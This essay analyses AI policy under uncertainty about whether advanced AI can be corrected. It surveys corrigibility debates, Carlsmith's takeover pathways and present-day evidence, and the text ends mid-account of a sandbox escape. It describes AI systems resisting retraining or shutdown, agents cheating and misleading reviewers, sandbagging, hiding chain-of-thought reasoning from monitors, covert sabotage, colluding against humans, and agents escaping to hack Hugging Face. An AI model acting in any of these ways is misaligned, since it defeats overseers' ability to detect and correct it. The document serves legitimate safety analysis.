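# Choosing AI policy when no one knows whether advanced AI can be corrected

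## What correcting an AI system means and why policy depends on it

AI policy consists of the laws, standards and agreements that govern how companies and governments develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on a guess about what happens after something goes wrong. With most technologies, somebody finds the fault, the maker recalls or patches the product, regulators tighten the rules, and later versions are safer. Many researchers expect advanced AI to follow the same pattern. Others think the first serious fault in a sufficiently capable system would be permanent, because the system might prevent anyone from repairing it. In the correctable case, people can repair serious faults in time, while in the uncorrectable case they cannot repair even the first.

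A government has to choose an AI policy before it knows whether advanced AI can be corrected, and a policy that suits one case can be very bad in the other. Suppose it chooses light rules, which let development proceed under existing law and voluntary standards. If AI can be corrected, this may be the best choice, because people get the benefits early and repair faults as they appear. If it can't, the same choice may end in a disaster that nobody can undo. A long halt, meaning an enforced stop of several years to the development of more capable AI, might avert that disaster. But if faults were repairable all along, the halt would delay medical and economic progress by years and protect against very little.

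David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a more general version of this problem in 1980. According to Croy's reconstruction in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose design and use a government could easily have altered in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but the car is very hard to alter. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can detect a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense.

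Collingridge called this property "corrigibility". AI researchers use the same word more narrowly, for an AI system's own disposition to accept correction or shutdown. Below, "corrigibility" has this narrower meaning, and "correctability" refers to the broader property.

### Four steps and a deadline

Correctability is a matter of whether people can notice a serious fault in an AI system, decide to act, repair or stop the system, and have the repair hold, all before the harm is permanent. Each step takes time, so there is a timing condition:

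$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{repair}} + t_{\text{hold}} < T$$

Here $T$ is the time from when the fault begins to act until the harm becomes permanent, and $t_{\text{hold}}$ is the time it takes to make sure the fault will not come back. If people cannot complete some step at all, its time is infinite and the condition fails whatever $T$ is.

In the uncorrectable case, "permanent" harm means a loss after which nobody can try again, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, in which any fatal accident is permanent for its victims.

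Suppose a bank installs a faulty update at 9:00, and its software starts sending some payments twice. Staff notice at 9:40. Managers agree at 10:00 to withdraw the update, engineers restore the old version by 10:20, and an hour of monitoring confirms that the duplicates have stopped. The whole correction takes two hours and twenty minutes. If payments become final at 18:00, the bank has nine hours and can reverse every duplicate. If they become final after ten minutes, the same response comes too late for most of them. If the update also erased the old version and disabled the channel through which engineers install software, they may never be able to repair the system, however late the deadline.

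In November 1982, NASA permanently lost contact with its Viking 1 lander on Mars while trying to repair it. Engineers could not reach the lander by hand, so they had built it to accept software updates by radio. An update meant to deal with a failing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander stopped receiving. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses the story to argue that superintelligent AI would allow only one attempt. He concludes that a repair channel eases the problem of an unreachable machine without removing it. The story shows that the means of repair can itself break, but the analogy has limits. AI may be easier to correct than the lander because technicians can walk up to most of the computers that run it today, or harder because, unlike a space probe, it could have a strategy of its own.

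A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay explains this in control engineering terms, saying that a system is lost when it drifts off course faster than its controller can steer it back. By this account, Viking failed because the rate of correction dropped to zero. The Mars Observer probe, which NASA lost just before it was due to enter orbit, failed because a problem went undetected. Fuel vapour had probably built up in its pipes for eleven months, and no sensor registered it.

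With AI, there are reasons to worry about every term on the left of the inequality. Problems are hard to notice if a system behaves differently in testing than in use, a possibility that the American research organisation RAND raises in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. RAND also finds that companies' safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, which could delay the decision to act. There may be little time to decide, because an AI malfunction could spread across connected networks in minutes, whereas an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

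One remedy is to decide in advance. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes automatic circuit breakers for failures caused by systems interacting faster than people can supervise. These are modelled on the rules that suspend trading when a stock market falls too fast. For an AI system that works against its operators, he recommends deliberate escalation instead, because such a system adapts to each measure taken against it.

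Stopping a system and repairing it also affect the inequality differently. An engineer who switches off a faulty system in five minutes may push the deadline back by months, gaining time for a proper repair. Gruetzemacher cautions that the stop must last until someone has removed the threat. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on other machines, and if operators restore normal service too early, they face the same threat again.

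### A model, a deployment and a society

"Correcting AI" can mean retraining a model, withdrawing a deployment, or changing the habits and institutions of a society that depends on AI. Corrigibility helps a lot with retraining, somewhat with withdrawal, and hardly at all with changing society.

A model, the trained program itself, may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The usual remedy is more training. However, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) explains that a system can usually achieve a goal better if it keeps that goal. A system that has only partly learned what its developers wanted may therefore have an incentive to avoid the training that would teach it the rest. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the system no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown.

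Soares and colleagues (2015) give an earlier and broader account, whose conditions Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. These conditions match three of the four steps fairly well. Honesty helps people notice a fault, tolerance of alteration lets them repair it, and the upkeep of safety measures helps the repair hold. None of the conditions helps people decide, so even a perfectly corrigible system could go uncorrected because a divided board or a frightened ministry never gives the instruction.

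A deployment is the set of model copies in use and everything they can access. Retraining produces a better model but leaves the old copies running. If they all run on one company's servers, the company can replace them in an afternoon. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, no recall will reach every copy, and some users will have modified theirs. Corrigibility then helps only if the order to stop reaches whoever runs the copy and they want to pass it on. When ordinary shutdown fails, the remaining options are blunt. Gruetzemacher lists what an out-of-control system would need to operate worldwide (data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power) and proposes cutting these off in proportion to the danger. In the most extreme case, a government would shut down critical infrastructure, including power, and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent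 something worse.

The damage from shutting AI systems down depends on how much the society relies on them. Suppose a hospital has let AI set doses and schedule operations for ten years and no longer employs anyone who can do either. The system would stop as soon as someone asked, but stopping it would seriously harm patients. Gruetzemacher counts this as its own form of loss of control, in which people lose skills, control over infrastructure, or the collective ability to decide to switch the systems off, without any AI having to resist them.

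Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the way other technologies and institutions grow up around a technology until changing it means changing them too. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features he found in technologies that respond slowly to error: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He drew them from cases such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Large AI data centres seem to have most of these features, though their software is far easier to replace than a reactor. Collingridge also thought competition makes the problem worse, because rivals racing to perfect one version of a technology stop looking for alternatives.

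### The two cases as ends of a range

An AI system can be correctable without being corrigible. If it resists shutdown but is too weak to prevent it, people can still shut it down. Correctability is a harder question for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. The paper considers what could make this happen. The system might truly value accepting the constraints, but that would mean somebody had already solved the problem of giving it the right values. Its architecture might make escape impossible at any level of ability, but nobody has demonstrated such a design. Or it might lack the ability to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. The paper also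 leaves open the possibility that a capable system would decide to be corrigible because human trust is useful to it.

Control of weak AI systems relies heavily on their inability to escape, and that safeguard weakens as systems improve. Correctability may therefore fall as capability rises, though not necessarily smoothly, and better monitoring or faster shutdown could offset the decline. Thorstad doubts that existing arguments show shutdown to be difficult in the situations that matter most, where a system's actions would lead to catastrophe.

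The correctable and uncorrectable cases are therefore best thought of as the ends of a range. The 2026 International AI Safety Report already allows for more than one outcome. Its definition of loss of control, which Gruetzemacher adopts, covers situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a finer scale for warning signs, running from scattered incidents, through consistent patterns across many deployments, to a level at which corrective measures no longer work.

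Different systems can be at different points on the range in the same year. A customer-service program that runs on its maker's own servers is near the correctable end. A more capable system that writes and runs its own code on thousands of outside machines is further from that end, even if its developer is more careful.

Policy can also change where a system falls on the range. Gruetzemacher's main hope is that physical and cryptographic safeguards, such as a manual shutoff for power plants that no software can override, would make some "impossible" recoveries merely "extremely costly". That outcome would still be grim, but people would be able to act.

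California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both use the term "loss of control", but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) argues that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of what it means. Breaking correction into steps at least lets them ask which step they expect to fail.

A good record of repairs does not establish how correctable a future system will be. Yudkowsky points out that a large undertaking can allow only one attempt even though many of its parts allow several. In 1940, France could lose a skirmish and keep fighting, but it could not lose the campaign and then rebuild its fortifications. Much of the disagreement between researchers is about whether people can learn enough from small, survivable AI failures to prevent a large one.

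### Risk, deep uncertainty and robust policy

If everyone agreed that the uncorrectable case had, say, a one in fifty chance, choosing a policy would be a problem of risk. Insurers deal with risk when they price car insurance, since they don't know who will crash but have a good idea of how many people will. Deep uncertainty is worse than risk. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities for its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes.

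Advanced AI seems to meet every condition. Researchers disagree about whether lessons from today's systems will carry over to much more capable ones, which is a dispute about the model. They also assign very different probabilities to catastrophe. People who agreed on both could still disagree about how many years of delay in medical progress to accept for a somewhat lower chance of permanent disaster.

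In this position it makes sense to look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures, though it may be best in none of them. A farmer who can't tell whether the season will be wet or dry may sow a variety that does tolerably in both, even though a neighbour who guesses right will have a better harvest. Compromising between the policies that suit each future is a different strategy, and often a poor one. For example, a halt long enough to forfeit large benefits but too short for anyone to learn how to make AI safer would do badly whether or not advanced AI can be corrected. The decision rule determines what counts as acceptable and how to choose among the policies that qualify.

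Croy objects to all advice of this kind because ease of correction takes money and time, which are limited. In AI, for example, some methods of making systems accept shutdown reduce performance, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. Croy argues that deciding how much correctability to aim for requires some prediction of how frequent and severe mistakes will be, and that someone completely ignorant of this might as well choose at random. He concludes that developers should always keep some easily corrected options among those they pursue, and that the case for going further depends on prediction.

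He is right about complete ignorance, but deep uncertainty is milder. People who cannot agree on the probability of the uncorrectable case can still describe it, estimate what each policy would do in it, and look for evidence of how close a given system comes to it.

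## Why researchers disagree about whether mistakes could be repaired

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that people can learn something from AI failures they survive, but they disagree about whether people can learn enough in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for about two decades that people may not. He published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* in May 2026 ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), and some of the most useful replies are in the comments beneath it. Much of the argument is about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

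### A project with one chance

Yudkowsky considers a project to have one chance if a large enough failure would end it, no matter how many small trials came before. A new shoe company can throw away dozens of prototypes, but it usually gets one chance to succeed as a business because it can't keep making shoes once its money runs out.

Yudkowsky's main example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA lost when an update for its worn battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing but never regained contact. He compares the radio link to an aeroplane's wings, which keep the plane up without making it weightless, so it falls if they fail.

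One reader of this example pointed out that the fault came from Earth, where more care could have caught it, so it didn't take a real mission to reveal it. Another explained that the engineers were short of time because a nickel-cadmium battery does not survive a complete discharge. Waiting could also have lost them the lander. Developers who find a serious fault in a working AI system could face the same choice between a hurried repair and a dangerous delay.

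In the other two examples, thorough preparation was not enough. NASA understood the physics of the Mars Observer probe very well, but no test on Earth had reproduced the slow leak that probably destroyed it. French planners in the 1930s expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest. The Germans crossed it faster, and so got past the Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts.

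For AI, the most important part of the argument is about testing. People can count on surviving a failed experiment only if the system is too weak to kill them or is in a setting where it can't. A safe test therefore differs from the dangerous condition in at least that respect. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A thief who can think ahead returns the ten. A capable AI system could likewise behave well as long as it judged that a takeover would fail, and its developers would see only good results. The comparison assumes that the system has its own aims and the patience to hide them, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

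### How much small failures teach

In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to an earlier version of the argument. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected experiments to provide plenty of feedback, as they do in ordinary research and development. Sam Marks, now a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, added that systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them.

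Yudkowsky denies ever claiming that early trials teach nothing. A commenter who takes his side imagines a painter wondering whether she will sell enough pictures to cover the rent. Telling her that selling pictures brings in money doesn't tell her whether she will earn enough. Another reader went back to the 2022 essay that Christiano was criticising, found it extremely negative about what weaker systems can teach, and concluded that Christiano had exaggerated only mildly.

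Marks restated his position in 2026 in a way that makes the disagreement easier to see. At each level of AI capability, he thinks, there is some probability of a catastrophe that nobody can undo. If $p_i$ is that probability at level $i$, given that people came through the earlier levels, then the chance of coming through all $N$ levels is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_N).$$

Marks expects preparation with weaker systems to lower these probabilities substantially. People can study these systems, use them for safety research, and strengthen society's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the later ones. He also expects the series to end, either in catastrophe or when people can hand over to AI systems that will manage the problem properly from then on.

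Another commenter observes that if the series did not end, learning a little each time would not be enough. In one invented case, the risk is 1/2 at the first level, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. The chance of surviving nine levels is only one in ten, and it keeps falling towards zero with further levels. In a second invented case, the risk falls much faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, and the chance of survival never drops below one half. People learn from experience in both cases, but they learn fast enough only in the second.

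Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, treats being a "first" try as a matter of degree. The eleventh flight of an identical space capsule is hardly a first try, even with new astronauts aboard. The first rocket to reach orbit, however, faces conditions that no earlier flight has faced. He places new AI models partway towards the rocket. Developers usually change many things at once between models. A capable model may also be able to distinguish a real research programme from a test, and its conclusions may change as it learns more.

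If there were only one critical try and people were no more optimistic than usual, Kokotajlo would guess that they had about a two in three chance of success. If they had to pass two independent tries at those odds, failure would be more likely than success, since the chance of passing both is 4/9. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if the companies go ahead with their present plans, though he admits that he has no good way of calculating this. He says people could improve the odds with realistic tests that a system cannot recognise, which would make the critical try more like something they had done before, and with layers of monitoring, which could make a failure less damaging.

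Spaceflight offers some evidence that lessons carry over best when people reuse the same hardware. According to a former aerospace engineer in the comments, about half of the small, cheap satellites called cubesats launched up to 2009 never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about a fifth. He attributes most of the improvement to companies that launched many identical satellites and to beginners who bought parts that had already flown. Successive AI models are not copies of one another, though they share methods and components.

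*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* is more hopeful about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that some limits carry over completely. AlphaGo became better at the board game Go than any human but never started playing chess, because its designers could strictly enforce what it did. Physicists also knew before they exploded the first atomic bomb that it would not ignite the atmosphere. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay draws the opposite lesson from the bomb, arguing that first exploding one a tenth of the size would reveal little about whether the full-size bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

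I think these two points are compatible. Calculations reassured the physicists in a way that testing smaller bombs could not have. Similar reassurance about AI would need a theory of how very capable systems behave, and the optimistic essay concedes that strict limits on general AI are still a long way off.

### Attackers also get one chance

Several commenters object that the Maginot Line was never supposed to defeat Germany on its own. French planners wanted to push any attack into the Low Countries, where their field army could meet it in one decisive battle and spare France another long war of attrition. By the commenters' account, the forts diverted the attack as planned, but the army lost the battle. This correction changes which part of the plan failed, but France still could not fight the battle again.

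A more damaging objection is that Germany's plan also had only one chance, and it worked. In a war both sides may get a single attempt, and one of them usually wins, so we can learn little about a side's odds from the fact that it has only one chance. An AI system attempting a takeover might also have only one chance, with people ready to shut it down if it failed.

If an AI gets only one attempt against humans, how much that limits it depends on how the two sides compare. A grandmaster can expect to beat a baby in a single game of chess. An AI might also get several attempts if people failed to notice the early ones or could not find every copy. Even a failed attempt could do permanent harm to humans, for example if the AI released an engineered virus and then could not keep itself running. A string of clumsy, harmless attempts might persuade officials that the danger was small while teaching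 later systems what to avoid. By contrast, a commenter who favours close monitoring of AI systems expects people to be better placed once they have caught one in the act, in which case each failed attempt would add to what they know.

### Four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to pin down when a first critical try, one where people could not learn from failure, would take place with AI. He first argues that such tries are not always alarming. Anyone who drinks from a newly opened bottle of water is making one, since they could not learn from a deadly poison, but poison is so unlikely that nobody minds. Having one chance matters only when failure is reasonably likely. People also get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Someone who thinks such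 practice is impossible with AI therefore has to argue for that separately.

Carlsmith looks for the point at which AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Before that point, people can prevent a takeover whatever the systems want. Afterwards, safety depends on the systems' motives, and people may not notice the change. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, which leave people different chances to correct a mistake.

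An AI agent with a unilateral advantage could take over without help from any other. This leaves very little room for correction, because one bad choice by that agent would be enough. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this situation, and should try to, by keeping power widely distributed and improving defences as AI improves. That would be difficult if one system could copy and improve itself far faster than everyone else could respond.

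A group of agents has a coordination advantage if they could take over together and are able to arrange it. This is harder to avoid, because the obvious way to restrain one superintelligent agent is to have others watch it, and the watchers may together have more power than the people relying on them. People could still correct mistakes if enough of the agents refused to join in. Carlsmith suggests denying the agents private channels for planning, and relying where possible on people and tools that are not agents.

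AI agents might not need to communicate to overwhelm people. Enough of them could do so by seeking power within a short period, each for its own reasons. Carlsmith calls this a short-term correlation advantage. A war might make seeking power attractive to many agents at once. One agent's visible attempt might also prompt others to act before people tightened their controls. Cutting off communication between agents does not remove this danger, and people would have little time to respond.

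A long-term correlation advantage is similar, but the attempts can be further apart in time. Suppose one agent escapes from a laboratory, and six months later another escapes in a different country. If people have fully contained the first by then, they face one problem at a time. AIs have this kind of advantage only if people would lose control even at that slower pace. It is therefore easier to prevent than the short-term kind, but it would be worse to live with because loosely related failures would be enough to cause disaster.

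### When testing stops finding faults

Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and try again. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, reasons that people will probably cope if this works for advanced AI, so most futures that end in catastrophe are ones where it fails. It may fail because capability rises too quickly, because a system hides its faults, or because nobody asks the right question. In one of his examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and the user publishes the plans without asking whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb.

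Wentworth concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails. This advice is about where extra research does the most good, and it would hold even if those cases were fairly unlikely.

Some researchers hope that AI systems would help to find their own faults. Christiano suggested that a roughly corrigible system would try to become more corrigible, because it would predict that its overseers prefer a closer approximation of their wishes. Developers would then only have to get the system into the target's "basin of attraction", a mathematical term for the set of starting points from which a system moves towards the same end. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, similarly proposes giving an AI the goal of empowering the people in charge of it without manipulating them. He expects that an almost corrigible AI would help them to correct its remaining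 flaws.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from December 2025, disputes this with an analogy. A new kind of cargo ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years at sea, but it can be tested only on a lake. The builder can find and fix leaks and drag on the lake. To prepare for the storm, though, the builder has to estimate the effects of waves, salt and human error and design for them. The AI equivalent of the storm is a system that has completed ten large research projects, helped to redesign itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers have no reliable way to estimate how that will affect its goals. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train the system on examples of it, which may remove the cause or may only teach the system to pass the test.

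Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has 100 faults, tests can reveal 90 of them, and each round of testing fixes half of the visible ones that remain. About three visible faults are left after five rounds, and almost none after ten. The ten faults that no test could reveal all remain, though the test results look excellent. A roughly corrigible AI would help if it could point out some of those ten. According to the essay, it probably could not find many, because it would be guessing about its own future much as the developers are.

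In the comments, a critic asks why there could be no middle stage, in which the AI has begun to notice that its goals are shifting and still wants to tell somebody. The essay's author accepts that this could happen but expects most changes to be sudden, as when a person sees that a habit is pointless and immediately stops endorsing it. The critic replies that people often keep habits they no longer endorse, and that people usually lose religious faith in stages, with doubts that an attentive pastor might notice. The author agrees that the comparison is fair and that developers might sometimes succeed in the pastor's role.

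The essay's author calls the iterative approach nearly certain to fail, but bases this on imagining in detail how a system could pass every test and still go wrong. The author acknowledges that this method can mislead in either direction, which seems important to me. Someone good at inventing flaws will find too many, and someone attached to the intended design will miss some. The method does show that passing every test leaves many possibilities open, but it gives no good measure of how likely the bad ones are. The author sees one way for the approach to end well, in which developers realise they can no longer reliably find and fix faults, and pause while they look for designs they understand better.

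### The questions of fact behind the dispute

Researchers disagree partly about how well lessons transfer from one AI system to the next. Developers can measure some of this by recording whether a repair to one model still works in its successor, and whether old faults helped them predict new ones. One commenter cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock to argue that nothing is wholly unlike what came before, so people who expect a sudden break with experience should have to justify it. A long record of successful transfer would strengthen the case for correctability, but it could not include the step to a system able to take over. People would still have to judge how much larger that step was than the ones they had measured.

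How fast AI capability rises matters mainly relative to how fast mistakes can be corrected. France, for example, had only days to replace fortifications that had taken years to build. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that an AI crisis might unfold slowly enough for governments to ban training more powerful models while it was happening. Marks would also welcome more time with weaker systems. According to the essay on the corrigibility basin, speed makes little difference at present, because developers who can't see the important faults gain little from more time.

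How visible a fault is depends partly on its kind. A system that cheats to get a higher score may do so openly, whereas one that is waiting for a chance to seize power has every reason to hide it. One commenter therefore thinks the dispute depends on how often a failure of alignment would produce a system that seeks power. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings could help by exposing a dangerous plan in time to stop it, but only if someone acts on what they find. Another commenter expects that a company that caught its system plotting would carry on anyway, for fear that a rival would overtake it. Something similar may have happened before the Chernobyl disaster. According to a reader familiar with Russian nuclear engineering, at least two people had worked out how the reactor could explode, but the authorities thought the repair too expensive and relied on a rule in the manual.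 The operators could not follow the rule reliably because the control system did not display the number they needed.

Finally, researchers disagree about whether AI systems would act together against people. Many safety plans assume they would not, since they use some systems to monitor others. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to bargain with each other and divide the gains, leaving humans with nothing. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent such bargains among systems only somewhat more capable than humans, but doubts that this would work for much more capable ones. Developers can test whether today's models report misconduct by other models or help conceal it. They should also check how similar the monitoring systems are to the ones they monitor. If both are copies of the same model, one fault could affect them all even if they never communicated.

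## What evidence from present systems shows about correction

People can't safely experiment on a system able to take control from them, but they can fix faults in present systems and watch how well institutions respond when a system misbehaves. How much the results should change anyone's view of whether advanced AI can be corrected depends on how much more likely those results would be if one answer were true than if the other were.

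This example uses invented numbers. A minister thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that advanced AI is uncorrectable. Developers repair a fault in one model and test whether the repair still works in its successor. The minister expects a 90 per cent chance of a pass if advanced AI is correctable and a 60 per cent chance if it is not. Out of 100 such situations, AI would be correctable in 60, and 54 of those would produce a pass. It would be uncorrectable in the other 40, and 24 of those would produce a pass. So 24 of the 78 passes come from situations where AI is uncorrectable, and a pass should lower the minister's estimate from 40 per cent to about 31 per cent. Of the 22 failures, 16 come from those situations, so a failure should raise the estimate from 40 per cent to about 73 per cent.

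The same calculation is shorter with odds. Writing $U$ for the uncorrectable case and $C$ for the correctable one,

$$\frac{P(U\mid\text{pass})}{P(C\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(U)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid U)}{P(\text{pass}\mid C)}=\frac{40}{60}\times\frac{60}{90}=\frac{4}{9},$$

and odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or 31 per cent. A failure moves the minister further than a pass because repairs would seldom fail in the correctable case.

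If a pass is equally likely in both cases, the minister learns nothing from the test and shouldn't pay for it. The test is almost as uninformative if a system with hidden aims can usually detect that it is being tested. Suppose the pass rate in the uncorrectable case is 85 per cent instead of 60. A pass then lowers the minister's probability of that case from 40 per cent only to 39, and a failure raises it only to 50.

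Repeated tests help if they are independent. At the original rates, ten independent passes would lower the minister's estimate from 40 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if all ten tests have the same blind spot, the last nine may add almost no information, and the estimate should stay near 31 per cent.

### Repairing known faults

Some of the most detailed evidence that people can repair AI models comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They assigned AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten failures, including deception, power-seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

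For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small, freely available model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score came from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for that failure. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

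$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{old score}}.$$

For example, if a method raised a model's honesty score from 60 to 90 out of 100, it would have closed three quarters of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so they could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

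Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models had only learned to pass these tests. They kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, ran long adversarial conversations with an auditing tool called Petri, and tried the best methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. They rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The leading method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A developer who has only one test for a fault could therefore easily mistake a superficial repair for a real one.

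For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each working on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. For correctability, the speed matters more than who won. If people can find a workable repair in two days at a few dollars an hour, they need much less time between noticing a fault and fixing it.

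In another experiment, a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had produced 2,400 training examples that brought the early version to 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This resembles the plan of using each generation of AI to make the next one safe, but the gap in ability between these two models was small, and the plan would have to work across much larger gaps.

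The summary on Anthropic's website has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the important restriction "well-characterized." Someone had already noticed all ten failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks, so the study provides little evidence about whether repairs will last.

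Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods in the final results involved cheating. The monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so the two could share a fault. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

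Even honest agents could mislead their developers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results people struggle to check. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and the developers would then release a faulty model believing they had fixed it.

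Companies also repair models already in use. OpenAI stopped using a new model internally after it misbehaved on long tasks, turned the failures into tests, and retrained it. The company says improving on those tests led to safer behaviour when people used the model again. This example covers every step of correction, but OpenAI was assessing its own repair.

Successful repairs like these would be likely whether or not advanced AI can be corrected. Someone who expects the first serious fault in a superintelligent system to be permanent can still expect developers to remove sycophancy from a small model. The successes should therefore only slightly lower the probability that advanced AI can't be corrected, though widespread failure on models this weak would have been alarming.

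### Harder to observe

Repairs are harder to judge when a model knows it is being tested, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In OpenAI's o3 model, the training reduced covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a range of tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Evaluation awareness makes an uncorrectable model more likely to pass a test, so a pass is weaker evidence that a model can be corrected.

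The researchers could see this awareness because these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. That record is becoming less dependable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

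In most of these tests, people instructed Astra to hide, so the results show what it can do but are weak evidence of what it is inclined to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text. The company considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

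Better behaviour could explain the fall in flags, but so could reasoning that gives monitors less to find. OpenAI also reports that Astra stayed within its permissions better in other tests, so the improvement is probably real. Still, the fall in flags is weaker evidence of it because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

Design choices could make faults harder to notice. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and extending it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Developers therefore have some control over how easy faults are to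 notice, but a company that gives up a more efficient design may fall behind competitors that use it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. Agents got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

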